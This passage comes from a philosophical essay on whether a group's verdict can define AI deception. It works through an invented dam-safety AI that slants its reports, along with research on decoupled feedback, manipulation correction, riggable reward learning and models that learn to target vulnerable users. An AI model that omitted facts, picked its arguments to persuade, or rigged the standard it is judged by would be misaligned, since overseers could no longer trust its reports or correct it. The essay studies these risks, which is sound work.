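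An AI could also use the test to undermine a well-founded belief. Suppose the members trust their engineer partly because she is likeable and sounds confident. If the AI tells them this but leaves out her long record of correct readings, they may stop trusting her. When people give up a belief after hearing where it came from, this shows that the belief was badly founded only if the account they heard was fair.

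### Fair rules that don't mention deception

A defender of the standard can write rules for a fair discussion, as courts do, instead of trying to describe an undistorted one. The rules can be as plain as Putnam's conditions for seeing a chair. The table gives some examples for the dam panel.

| Rule | What it excludes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and its critics get equal time | Winning by sheer volume of text | A weak critic, or one who learned the subject from the AI's reports |
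| A source with no link to the AI confirms every factual claim | Invented readings and false claims about the gauges | True readings that the AI selected in order to mislead |
| The panel publishes its reasons | Mistakes that outsiders can spot | A bad standard that the outsiders share |
| Anyone who lives downstream may speak | A discussion among the dam's owners alone | Silence from people who don't know what the report left out |
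| A bribe or a threat cancels the vote | Votes that money or fear has won | Votes that a misleading argument has won |

These rules escape the definitional circle because a clerk can check whether each side had forty minutes, or whether a laboratory has any link to the AI, without having a view on what deception is. A rule limiting critics to "relevant" matters would bring the circle back, as a promise of all the "relevant" readings did.

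The rules could also make the verdict much better evidence of a report's accuracy. In the earlier invented figures, the panel accepted 90 out of 100 accurate reports and 92 out of 100 slanted reports that came with the AI's argument. Suppose that under the rules the panel still accepts 90 of the accurate reports but only 40 of the slanted ones. If it sees equal numbers of each kind, an accepted report has a 69 per cent chance of being accurate (90 out of 130), compared with 49 per cent before.

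The same rules give a strange result when used as a definition. The AI left out the high readings in all 100 slanted reports, for the same reason and with the same effect on readers who took the report at face value. But if the verdict defines deception, 60 of those reports were deceptive and 40 were not, and the difference might depend only on which critic spoke that day.

Legal verdicts also stand when the procedure was fair, as a defender might point out, but they settle what the state may do to someone, not what that person did. A jury acquitted Lizzie Borden in 1893, and Putnam could still say a century later that she may have been guilty. A regulator could likewise let a fair hearing decide whether the AI's developers pay a fine, without claiming that the hearing decides whether the AI deceived anyone.

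Even for that purpose, following the rules doesn't guarantee a good hearing. Habermas distinguished the formal rules of a debate from the requirement that participants test claims severely. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a neutral observer can see whether people kept to the rules, but only the participants can judge how severely they tested the arguments. The dam panel's members may believe that they questioned the AI closely when in fact they asked only questions they had learned from its reports.

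## The verdict of a group the AI has not influenced

If the dam panel learned its questions from the AI, an obvious remedy is to ask people the AI has not influenced. Eleven people from the next valley who have never read one of the AI's reports could decide whether statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks", is deceptive. Or one could keep the same eleven members and define deception by their counterfactual verdict, the one they would have reached if the AI had not influenced them.

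Either way, the method excludes all of the AI's influences, so nobody has to sort the good ones from the bad. But a panel needs some of those influences to judge anything.

### Judges outside the consequences

Decoupled feedback is judgment from people who have not been affected by the action they are judging. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, credit the idea to work by Everitt in 2018. Decoupling is meant to remove the reward for persuasion. In the earlier invented figures, the argument about old gauges raised the panel's acceptance of slanted reports from 30 to 92 per cent. If people who never hear the argument give the verdict instead, acceptance stays at 30 per cent, however many panel members the argument convinces.

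Whether an evaluation is decoupled from an action also depends on when people make it. They make a foresight evaluation before the AI acts, using a prediction of what the action would do, and a hindsight evaluation afterwards, usually after living through the consequences. An action can't change anyone's mind before it happens, so a foresight evaluation is decoupled from the action it concerns, but not from earlier ones. A panel that has read the AI's reports for three years can judge next week's report in advance and still apply what it learned from the old ones. Hindsight evaluations can also be decoupled if the judges live somewhere the action didn't reach.

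### Judging a future before it happens

The imaginary AI in Christiano and colleagues' report guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that its owners can't follow. The basic scheme has three steps:

1. A model predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a given sequence of actions.
2. People watch the predicted footage and rate it, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
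3. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

The weakness is that the raters judge footage, so a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would rate as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. Most of the report is about how to get information about such tricks out of the model. If that worked, the raters would be judging something close to what would actually happen.

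Suppose the AI at the dam is deciding whether to issue a slanted report. The model predicts that the panel will be delighted with it, the reservoir will stay full through the flood season, and nobody will survey the crack. In a hindsight evaluation, the delighted panel would judge the report. In a foresight evaluation, people see the predictions about both the panel's delight and the crack, and can reject the report.

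Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes his time to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. Judged by his final opinion, the advertisement did him good. But people who see this outcome in advance reject the advertisement, because they don't want to spend their lives on paperclips. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, also thinks people should judge such influences in advance, since a brainwashed person will by definition be happy about the brainwashing afterwards.

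Rejecting the advertisement doesn't require deciding whether it was manipulative. That is convenient for someone who wants to control an AI, but the group-verdict standard requires a judgment about whether the AI deceived anyone. The raters have only said which future they prefer, and people can prefer a future that begins with a lie.

### Averaging over possible selves

The paperclip outcome is easy to reject because it is absurd. For harder questions, Christiano and colleagues want people to defer to their later, wiser selves. But then the advertisement can influence the verdict again, because the viewer's later self has seen it and likes paperclips.

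They suggest consulting many of the viewer's possible later selves. Before he watches anything, the viewer has no strong preference between the many advertisements he might see, so he has no reason to trust one resulting self over another. Almost all of these selves think a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad. Only the one who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees, and the others outvote him. Nobody needs to understand how the advertisement works, but the method relies on manipulative advertisements being rare unless somebody has searched for them.

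Suppose the AI at the dam can choose between 1,000 introductory talks for the panel, all equally acceptable in advance. The panel would find B deceptive after hearing any one of 990 of these talks, but not after hearing any one of the other ten. If the AI picks one of the ten, it changes the actual panel's verdict, but 99 per cent of the possible panels would still find B deceptive.

The method is less helpful when opposite results are about equally common. In the earlier reading-list example, one order led the panel to find B deceptive by eight votes to three, and the opposite order led it to clear B by seven to four. Averaging the votes gives six against B and five for it, so B is deceptive, but giving each panel a single vote produces a tie.

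A commenter on Byrnes's essay worked through a similar problem. An AI can give someone a series of experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The first moves her by 1/2 in either direction, the next by 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. If the AI chose the direction each time, it could move her by almost 1. But if both directions are equally likely at each step, her possible selves are spread evenly around her present view, and most ways of averaging them leave her where she is. Now suppose a single powerful experience would move her by 1 towards cats. Giving equal weight to having it and not having it moves the average by 0.5, but someone who thinks it would rarely happen by itself would give it less weight. The average depends on how likely each influence is assumed to be, and it is hard to say what the right probabilities would be for introductory talks at a dam.

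Averaging can also give the wrong answer when the people who are right are a minority. Christiano and colleagues imagine that slight changes in the air would slowly drive people crazy. People would then be crazy in most possible atmospheres, and their opinions would outweigh those of the few breathing normal air. Christiano and colleagues propose presuming that the average is right but letting other considerations override it, such as which situation is most like the one humans are adapted to. In the dam example, the panel that disagrees with the others might be the only one that happened to meet a good engineer.

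Christiano and colleagues called this their current best guess and said that formalizing it would involve many complications. The commenter on Byrnes's essay recalled that Lukas Finnveden thought about the problem further and came to believe the sketch wouldn't be enough.

### A chain of delegates

The later selves also have to be people worth trusting. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a person compares possible versions of herself a day from now, using the AI's answers about what happened to each. If one version ate all her meals and another missed a meal, she would probably rather trust the first. That version then chooses a delegate for the following day, and so on. The last delegate in a long chain judges what the AI should do today. The AI predicts all these choices, so nobody has to wait for them.

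Christiano has also explained the idea with an example in which he watches a person in 2030. He doesn't expect to be able to tell whether things are going well for that person, so he would ask someone in 2029, after someone in 2028 had vouched for how things were going in 2029. Similarly, the 2028 dam panel could check how the 2029 members had learned about risk, and the 2029 panel could judge the 2030 report. Each panel would only have to judge circumstances close to its own.

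Small mistakes could accumulate. In an invented example, if each panel had a 98 per cent chance of approving a sound successor, and an unsound panel never recovered, the chance of getting through thirty steps safely would be 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk. They compare the process to a bucket brigade and reply that ordinary life works the same way, since people's choices today affect who will be choosing tomorrow. That answer is reasonable for someone growing up in normal surroundings, but it is less reassuring when an AI gains from every mistake.

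One proposal is to ask delegates in one possible future to evaluate a different one, so that an AI can't improve its rating by making the people in a future easy to satisfy. But Christiano has pointed out that judges might rate their own world much higher than the alternatives. Someone who realises that her upbringing went wrong may not want to report it, because she wouldn't exist in a future where the AI had avoided the mistake.

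Christiano has in mind something like a whitelist, on which people put the influences they want, rather than having these judges examine each of the AI's actions for signs of manipulation. The dam panel might list the gauge, the inspection archive, a visiting engineer and a standard textbook on concrete. Nobody then has to define manipulation, and a new trick is excluded because nobody listed it. But a new kind of crack sensor would also be excluded until the members added it, and they would first need to learn about it from somebody.

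### How hindsight creeps back

Present judges can only use foresight if they understand the future they are judging. A predicted valley in 2060 may have unfamiliar technology, customs and attitudes to risk. If its people seem content, the judges may be unable to tell whether the dam is safe or somebody has taught them not to worry. The judges may then be tempted to rate the future by how happy its people look. If they do, the verdict effectively comes from the people the AI has influenced.

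The kind of prediction the judges receive can also cause this. They can look for water if they see predicted footage of the foundations, but if they read the predicted minutes of the panel's meetings, they learn what the panel will think, which the AI may have changed. In the extreme case, the prediction consists only of the future panel's verdict, and consulting the present judges adds nothing.

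Footage can also mislead, but changing it takes something blatant, such as tampering with a camera, which truthful answers about the camera would reveal. Christiano also counts as basic evidence whether people are living normal lives, eating normal food and breathing normal air. Those facts help show that the valley's residents are safe. They reveal little about B, because whether a report misled the panel depends on what its members came to believe, and the easiest way to find that out is to ask them.

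### What if the AI had done nothing?

One could also estimate what the actual panel would have thought without the AI, instead of looking for uninfluenced judges. In 2024 Max Harms proposed such a measure in his work on corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. He would compare people's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing, and penalise the difference. According to Byrnes, Harms meant this as a stopgap because he didn't know how to distinguish manipulation from good counsel. The penalty would discourage both, even when the counsel is a harmless talk about the history of philosophy.

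Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. For example, a panel member who wants a full reservoir on Monday may want it lowered on Tuesday because the AI has reported a high reading. Harms replied that he was concerned only with terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and not with plans for getting them. In his view, an AI can tell him that a shop is closed, even though this changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection.

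Harms's distinction would catch the essay about needless evacuations, which changes how much the members mind a false alarm, but not the argument about old gauges if that argument changes only their factual beliefs. Extending the baseline to beliefs would catch the argument but also penalise an accurate report, since the members wouldn't have known the readings if the AI had done nothing. A verdict on B depends on both beliefs and values, so neither version of the baseline gives a usable standard for deception.

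The length of the imagined inactivity also matters. If the AI had done nothing for three years, the panel might have hired another adviser, and nobody knows what its members would now think. Harms prefers a short interval. He imagines an AI with a tiny chance of freezing in any given minute, and compares people's values with what they would be if it had just frozen. This is much easier to estimate, but the comparison can miss a slow change. If each weekly report moves the panel's standard of fairness by one point on a 100-point scale, no single report changes it much, but it moves 52 points in a year. Harms acknowledges that with a short interval, people's values can end up far from where they would have been if the AI had never acted.

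### The exposure problem

Uninfluenced judges still have to read the report, which exposes them to the AI's influence, so the causal circle remains. The people from the next valley are in a better position than the panel because they will have read one report instead of three years' worth. But that report contains the argument about old gauges, which may convince them too.

A regulator could limit what the judges see.

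| What the judges receive | What they can judge | How the AI can still influence them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | Everything in it, including tone and emphasis | Through any of its arguments |
| The panel's summary of the report | The main claims | Through what it has taught the panel to leave out |
| A list of the readings in the report, with the full archive | Which readings are missing | Through its choice of what to record in the archive |
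| The panel's answers to factual questions before and after reading, with the full archive | Whether the report left members with false beliefs | Through the archive, or by helping to write the questions |

The before-and-after questions are probably the best of these for decoupling. Suppose that before reading the report, four of the eleven members believed an inspection had found a crack this year, and afterwards only one did. The archive shows that inspectors did find a crack in June. Judges can tell, without reading the report, that it led people away from the truth.

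They can't yet tell whether the report was deceptive, because three careless readers might have misunderstood a clear sentence. Somebody has to read the report to rule that out. The archive also contains no correct answer to how worried the members should be, so judges would have to use their own standard. If they know little about dams, they may need someone to teach them first. Byrnes argues that the kind of AI he studies couldn't successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. If only the AI knows the subject well enough to teach the judges, its teaching will be another attempt to change what people think.

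Evaluating the report before it affects the panel doesn't solve the problem. The judges can be told that the panel will become complacent without seeing the report's arguments, but an explanation of why it will become complacent has to include them. If the arguments are persuasive, the judges may decide that the panel would be right to relax.

The amount of exposure still matters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, most of the effect of a single conversation had faded five to ten months later. Judges who read one report and wait that long before voting may therefore be close enough to uninfluenced, provided the AI can't keep writing to them. They could instead try to correct for the report's effect, but that is a different method, because it doesn't depend on finding people the AI has not influenced.

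### When the condition changes the facts

The counterfactual verdict also has a logical problem, because the AI's actions can change whether a statement is true. Suppose the AI says "the dam meets the safety limit", which is true this morning because the AI opened the relief drains last night. If the AI had done nothing, the pressure would have passed the limit, and a panel that checked the gauge would have concluded that the statement was false and that anyone asserting it was misleading them. A definition based on that verdict classifies the statement as deceptive, although it is true and the AI has hidden nothing.

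Shope named this mistake the conditional fallacy. It can affect any definition of the form "something has a quality if and only if people would respond in a certain way under condition C". If C changes whether the thing has the quality, the response under C does not show whether it has the quality now. In 1982 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga used an argument of this kind against Putnam's account of truth. His argument resembles the problem that Wright discusses, in which the definition implies that an ideal discussion will take place one day.

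Removing only the AI's effects on the panel avoids the mistake about A. The drains stay open, and the uninfluenced members judge the dam as it actually is. Christiano and colleagues similarly distinguish the person who evaluates a world from the people living in it. But the uninfluenced members then need information about a world they don't live in. Someone could give them the gauge reading for A, but for B they would need the report, which brings back the exposure problem.

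### People compete to persuade each other

A group that no AI has influenced would still have been influenced by other people. The dam's owners may have hired a publicist, and the farmers may have spent years telling everyone that engineers exaggerate. Wei Dai has often made this point in reply to Christiano. People's views develop through social processes that involve competition, which can make it hard to distinguish the social influences we want from manipulation by people using AI advisers.

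This is a problem for Christiano's whitelist. Almost everyone would include conversations with neighbours on it, but the neighbours may be repeating the publicist's slogans, or something the owners' AI wrote for them. Byrnes has a related worry about any AI that learns what is good from human judgment and culture, because both can gradually shift. The people in the next valley may have picked up the AI's idea of a normal crack from a newspaper, even if they have never seen one of the reports.

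The AI's inactivity is also a poor baseline because others may manipulate people. Wei Dai objected to Harms's proposal on the grounds that if an AI must keep people's values as they would be without it, it can't protect those people from other manipulators. Harms thinks his short baseline would let the AI provide some protection, such as building people a secure fortress if they ask for one. Christiano and colleagues don't treat the default outcome as safe, because it may include manipulation by sophisticated adversaries.

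Suppose that, without the AI, the owners' publicist would have persuaded seven of the eleven panel members that a fair report needn't mention small cracks. An honest AI shows them what such cracks have done to other dams, and five of the seven change their minds. A dishonest AI leaves the cracks out of its report and says nothing about the publicist. Measured against the counterfactual verdict, only the honest AI has distorted the panel's judgment.

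## Correcting a verdict for the AI's influence

Another approach is to let the AI influence the panel and correct for that influence when interpreting the verdict. Someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can subtract two kilos instead of buying a new scale. Similarly, someone who knew how the AI's arguments affect the dam panel could work out how much evidence the panel's verdict provides about statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks".

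Christiano sketched a model of this in an online exchange with Wei Dai about a future in which everyone has an AI assistant. Dai asked what would happen if someone told their assistant to talk to Christiano, for years if necessary, until he adopted some ideology. Christiano's own assistant would screen the messages, and Dai asked how it could tell this campaign from normal conversation.

### Christiano's model

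The model has four parts:

- X is the judgment a person would reach after an idealised process of deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment the person actually gives.
- X″ is the assistant's best estimate of X after it has seen X′.
- M is a message that an attacker sends to distort X′, hoping that X″ will follow.

In the dam example, X is what the panel would conclude about B after ideal deliberation, X′ is the panel's actual verdict, and M might be the argument about old gauges. X″ is an outsider's estimate. This outsider, called the estimator, could be a regulator with her own AI.

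Christiano claims that if the estimator knows what the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in any direction the attacker can predict. He thought this was easy to derive and didn't write out the steps, which are short. E[X | I] is the average value of X given information I.

1. Let I be everything the attacker knows when choosing M. The estimator also knows I, and then sees M and X′, so X″ = E[X | I, M, X′].
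2. Before the verdict, the attacker expects X″ to be E[X″ | I, M] on average.
3. Averaging a best estimate over everything one might learn next gives the estimate one has now. So E[X″ | I, M] = E[X | I, M].
4. The attacker chose M using only I, so seeing M tells someone who already knows I nothing more about X. So E[X | I, M] = E[X | I].
5. M has dropped out, so the attacker expects the same X″ on average whichever message he sends.

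X″ can still rise or fall in a particular case. But if the attacker could foresee a rise, so could the estimator, and she would already have raised her estimate. The derivation also assumes that M can't change X itself, which is reasonable only if the ideal deliberation leaves M out or isn't swayed by it.

Christiano also claims that if M shifts X′ in a predictable direction, the estimator knows that M has made X′ less informative about X. This is often true, but the bathroom scale is a counterexample. Similarly, if M added exactly ten points to every rating, and no rating was cut off at the top of the range, the estimator could subtract ten and lose no information. She can't correct a yes-or-no verdict this way, because a persuasive message may lead the panel to give the same answer to fair and unfair reports.

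### What the correction does to the estimate

Suppose, with new invented figures, that half of all reports are fair. The panel calls 80 per cent of the fair reports fair, and also 30 per cent of the unfair ones. When it calls a report fair, the chance that the report really is fair is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73 per cent.

The AI then finds a message that raises the two rates to 95 and 90 per cent. The same calculation gives 0.475 / 0.925, or about 51 per cent.

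| | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports the panel calls fair | 55% | 92.5% |
| Estimate after the verdict "fair" | 73% | 51% |
| Estimate after the verdict "unfair" | 22% | 33% |
| Average estimate | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row illustrates Christiano's first claim. An estimator who didn't know about the message would still estimate 73 per cent after every favourable verdict, and her average estimate would rise to 69 per cent. Correcting for the message prevents this rise, but a favourable verdict then moves her estimate by only about one point. She would need about eighteen favourable verdicts, from separate panels that had read the message and judged independently, to get as much evidence as one favourable verdict gave her without the message.

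The AI's persuasion doesn't distort the corrected standard's verdicts, but the standard settles almost nothing about most reports. That may benefit the AI, since the group-verdict standard counts any report the group can't decide about as not deceptive.

Influence can also make people's judgments more informative. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers changed the questions they used to collect people's preferences. A system that learned from the answers to one new question reached near-optimal performance more often. Another new question helped only when there was a lot of data. At the dam, a good lesson on crack surveys might lead the panel to call 95 per cent of fair reports fair and only 10 per cent of unfair ones, so that a report the panel called fair would have a 90 per cent chance of being fair. Correcting a verdict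 therefore requires knowing how a message affects both rates.

### Persuasion without fooling anyone

Even if the AI can't change the average estimate, it may be able to change what people do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think the defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

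The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one 3/7 of the time. It produces an incriminating result in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases, and after each such result the judge is exactly 50 per cent sure of guilt. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

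The dam's regulator could end up in the same position. Suppose she clears every report that is more likely than not to be fair, so a 51 per cent chance is enough. Even though she corrects perfectly for the AI's message, the message still raises the share of reports she clears from 55 to 92.5 per cent, which serves the AI's goal.

If she requires 60 per cent instead, this message leads her to clear nothing. But the AI can look for a weaker message. If one led the panel to accept 95 per cent of fair reports and 63 per cent of unfair ones, her estimate after a favourable verdict would be just above 60 per cent, and she would clear 79 per cent of reports. A higher threshold limits how much the AI can gain but also makes it harder for honest reports to pass.

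### Does the estimator know what the AI knows?

The AI that wrote the report usually knows whether it left anything out. Suppose it knows that this report is unfair, while the estimator knows only that half of all reports are unfair. Without the message, the AI can expect her estimate to average 37 per cent, because the panel will probably notice the problem. With the message, it can expect 50 per cent. The AI can therefore predict that the message will raise her estimate by about 12 points. Christiano's first claim rules out such a predictable rise only when both sides have the same information.

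Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a related result about two people who start with different opinions. Under certain conditions, each expects better information to bring the other's opinion closer to her own initial opinion. An AI that thinks its report is unfair should therefore expect a well-functioning panel to hurt it, and can gain by making the panel less reliable.

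The estimator can respond by treating the message itself as evidence. With these figures, a fair report gets an average estimate of 63 per cent without the message and 50 per cent with it, so an honest AI would do better not to send it. If only unfair reports came with the message, the estimator could conclude that any report with it was unfair. But honest AIs also have reasons to explain themselves, and an estimator may not be able to tell a sound explanation of why some readings don't matter from an unsound one.

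*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game a measure. When the stakes rise or the measure becomes easier to manipulate, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game it and less about what they would naturally do. Similarly, a favourable verdict on a very capable AI may mainly be evidence that the AI is persuasive.

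Christiano defended equal knowledge by arguing that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one he expects to work best, an equally sophisticated defender can make the same prediction. This is plausible for a message's effect on the panel, but the estimator would still lack facts that only the reporting AI has seen, such as a gauge reading the AI deleted. Christiano listed a related complication, that attackers may have information about other people that the defender lacks.

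The estimator would also need help from an AI about as capable as the one she is checking, and she would have to trust it. If she had a trustworthy AI with all the same information, she could ask it what the report left out. She would then need the panel only to decide how much the omissions mattered.

Good data about panels in general can still mislead her about a particular panel. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others.

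Suppose the regulator supervises 100 panels and an AI uses its message on two of them. The overall share of unfair reports called fair rises only from 30 to 31.2 per cent. If she used the overall rates, she would give a report called fair a 72 per cent chance of being fair, but the correct figure for the two targeted panels is 51 per cent.

### Good arguments and selected arguments

Dai worried about an attacker whose AI imitates a normal conversation about philosophy or ethics but chooses its remarks to lead to a particular conclusion. This is subtler than a false claim that an assistant could point out, because the remarks may contain a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his assistant can detect. At the dam, the attack could be a long, friendly discussion of what someone writing a report owes its readers.

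Dai considered a filter that would predict what a person might naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in surprising ways for good reasons, and the filter would penalise them for it. Moral and philosophical progress would then depend on what the filters predicted. Christiano replied that he had a different approach in mind, in which an assistant would consider the effects of what someone said rather than judge whether the speaker was malicious.

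He suggested a simple version of Dai's attack, in which the attacker thinks of a few things a person might plausibly say and picks the one that most favours his conclusion. Suppose each natural remark is equally likely to move the panel's standard of fairness one point towards leniency or one point towards strictness. Over a long conversation with an honest speaker, the movements roughly cancel. An attacker who considers three remarks each time has a 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8 chance of finding one that moves the panel towards leniency. After 40 remarks, he can expect to have moved the panel about 30 points in that direction, although an honest person could have made any one of his remarks.

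The estimator can notice that about 35 of the 40 remarks favoured leniency. The chance of an honest speaker making at least that many such remarks is less than one in a million. The estimator can then discount further remarks that favour leniency, even if she can't find an error in any of them.

But a conversation can also move steadily in one direction because the arguments on that side are better. If the panel's old standard really was too strict, an honest engineer might also make 35 remarks out of 40 in favour of leniency. Christiano acknowledged this problem. The attacker has seen the remarks he rejected, but the defender hasn't, so she can't tell whether the remarks she hears are surprisingly favourable to one conclusion or whether good reasoning leads to it. He thought this problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender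 and her AI don't, or when she wants to rely on other people's deliberation for safety reasons. The dam panel depends on an AI that knows much more about the dam than its members do, so the first of these conditions often holds for the panel.

Developers could supply some of the missing comparison by having the reporting AI write a hundred versions of a paragraph and checking whether the one it sent was unusually persuasive. This would catch an AI that selects persuasive arguments while writing, but not one whose training had already selected for them, because all hundred versions would probably lean the same way.

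### Where the error rates come from

The correction also requires knowing that the panel accepts 80 per cent of fair reports and 30 per cent of unfair ones. To measure those rates, somebody has to know which reports are fair, which means knowing X in at least some cases. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of the real idealised process. The estimator can get the right answers about water pressure from a gauge, but for B she must already have a standard of fairness before she can correct the panel's.

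She can't avoid this by watching how the panel votes, because different error rates can produce the same number of favourable verdicts. If the panel calls 70 reports out of 100 fair, it may have received 70 fair reports and judged all 100 correctly, or it may have received 40 fair reports, recognised them all, and mistaken half of the other 60 for fair ones.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind about users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the outcomes. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. If a user misperceives outcomes at fixed rates that don't depend on her beliefs, her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user in a different environment, so no method that relies on the choices alone can reliably do better than guessing which user is which.

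An observer who intervenes can do more. Biechy and colleagues consider users whose confirmation bias grows stronger as they become more certain. The observer tests for this bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, but a sufficiently confident biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Their proof covers this kind of bias, but the test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes.

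The regulator could try something similar by planting reports with serious omissions and counting how many the panel accepts. This would be a good way to check whether the panel had stopped noticing hidden cracks. It would be less useful for borderline reports, because nobody could say in advance which verdict was right.

### Learning a standard from people one can influence

The derivation treats X as settled before the AI sends its message, but an AI may have to learn people's standard while acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave an early analysis of this situation. The AI learns a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and tries to score well on whichever rule it ends up with.

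A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right rule depends only on facts about the world, so that the AI's actions can reveal the rule but not change it. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h is the AI's history of actions and observations, and the sum is over all possible worlds μ. A process is unriggable if the AI's actions can't change the rule it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

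In their example, a child will become either a banker, which earns a reward of 10, or a doctor, which earns 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names.

| What the child believes about the parents | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | None, because either parent reveals the same answer |
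| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds stay even, but the choice can decide the answer |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks the goal by picking the parent |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother in order to get the easier goal. It still asks her if doing so loses one point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. A child can also refuse to learn. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the artificial agent asked neither, stayed officially undecided, and went straight for the banker's money. Its nominal score was 4.9, but its score by the standard the parents would have given it was −0.1.

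If an AI at the dam could choose which reviewer rules on B and knew who was lenient, it would be rigging its standard. Similarly, an AI that expected the panel to condemn a certain kind of omission might avoid raising the subject.

Keeping the average fixed doesn't prevent all manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays White or Black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent chooses the reversal and then loses on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

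They propose using the goal people would have given if nobody had switched the agent on. This makes the process uninfluenceable, but a counterfactual verdict has the problems already described. They also concede that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A panel that can revise its standards as it learns from experience is such a process. Making it unriggable could mean giving up that ability, which is a good reason for having a panel.

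### Which version of the panel should count?

If the AI changes what the panel values, knowing exactly how may not be enough to correct the verdict for the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that the designers know exactly what people want and how the AI's actions would change it. They still find no generally satisfactory objective for the AI.

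In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob material that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see it before he changes, but always does afterwards. If he rates each step by how he feels at the time, he gives the first exposure −100 and each later one +100. When there are three or more steps, an AI that maximises the total rating does best by converting him.

We may not be able to tell from the formal structure alone whose judgment to use, so somebody has to make a moral choice. Most readers will think the original Bob should decide, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. Bob's numbers could describe a panel member who hates her first lessons on crack surveys and later values them highly.

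They compare eight objectives, which the table applies to the dam.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The panel's at each moment | The AI gains by making the members easier to please |
| Final | The panel's at the end | Earlier objections to the AI's influence don't count |
| Initial | The panel's at the start | It can lock in old mistakes |
| Natural shifts | The panel's as it would have developed without the AI | It gives up on improvements the AI could bring |
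| Constrained real-time | The panel's at each moment, if the AI leaves its development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The panel's on the immediate step | Tricks that work at once still pay |
| Privileged | That of one version of the panel, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | That of every version the panel could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

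Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models with human feedback resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) later argued that a definition of alignment based on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish systems that respect human agency from those that shape what people want.

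Christiano's X corresponds most closely to the privileged objective, since the target is the judgment reached by one idealised process. Once somebody has chosen that process, his correction can help an estimator aim at X. But she can't use it to determine whether a panel that has come to care less about small cracks has lost or improved its judgment.

To avoid that choice, Carroll and colleagues propose the objective of unambiguous improvement. It allows the AI to influence people only if their present selves, and every version of them that could result, like the AI's overall course of action at least as much as its doing nothing. This would rule out the argument about old gauges if the unpersuaded panel objected to it. But it would also rule out an honest lesson on crack surveys if the panel could turn into one that would rather not know about cracks, because that version could veto the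 lesson too.

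## Tests of informed endorsement

Requiring approval from every version of the panel rules out too much. A weaker requirement is that the actual members approve of how the AI influenced them, and that manipulation couldn't have produced their approval. The panel's verdict on statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks", would then count only if the influences behind it passed some test. The table lists six candidate tests.

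| Test | An influence passes if | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People would keep the belief after learning how the AI produced it | Their answer after the disclosure |
| Later endorsement | They approve of the influence when they look back on it | Their answer afterwards |
| History | They didn't resist the belief as it formed, and wouldn't have if they had noticed it forming | How it formed, and what they were disposed to resist |
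| Content-independence | The same method would not have worked for just any claim | How the method performs on other claims |
| Truth-sensitivity | The method would have failed if the claim had been false | What people would have believed if the facts had been different |
| Indifference | The AI didn't choose its words for the belief they would produce | How the AI chose its words |

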